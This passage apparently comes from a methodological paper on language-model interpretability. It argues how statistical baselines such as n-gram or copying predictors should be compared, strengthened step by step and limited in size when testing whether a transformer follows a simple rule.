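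A baseline's fit to a model can be judged high or low only by comparison. One comparison is with another predictor's fit to the same model. If an n-gram baseline agrees with a transformer at 70% of positions and a predictor based on the proposed rule agrees at 85%, the n-gram fit is poor evidence that the transformer relies on n-gram counts. Another comparison is with the same baseline's fit to a different model. Michaelov and colleagues found that small transformers and models without attention heads made closely correlated predictions when trained on the same text. A baseline that fits one of them will probably fit the others too, so its fit is not evidence of a mechanism that only transformers have.

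A baseline's failure rules out only the version that the researcher tested, so the next step is to try a richer one. In the grid-tracing dispute, for example, the original baseline assumed perfect recall, so its failure did not rule out imperfect copying. Kam and colleagues call for a similar progression in language learning, from bigrams to trigrams and more powerful statistical models. For a language model, a researcher might try a baseline that allows longer matches, then one that allows approximate matches, then one that combines two separate copies into one answer. If the model succeeds where each of these fails, the case for a rule gets stronger.

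Strengthening the baseline also has a limit, because a large enough table can reproduce any model. Researchers should therefore report how much each baseline stores and how much of that they had to train. Once a baseline needs as much learning as the model, a match between them no longer supports the claim that the model is doing something simple.
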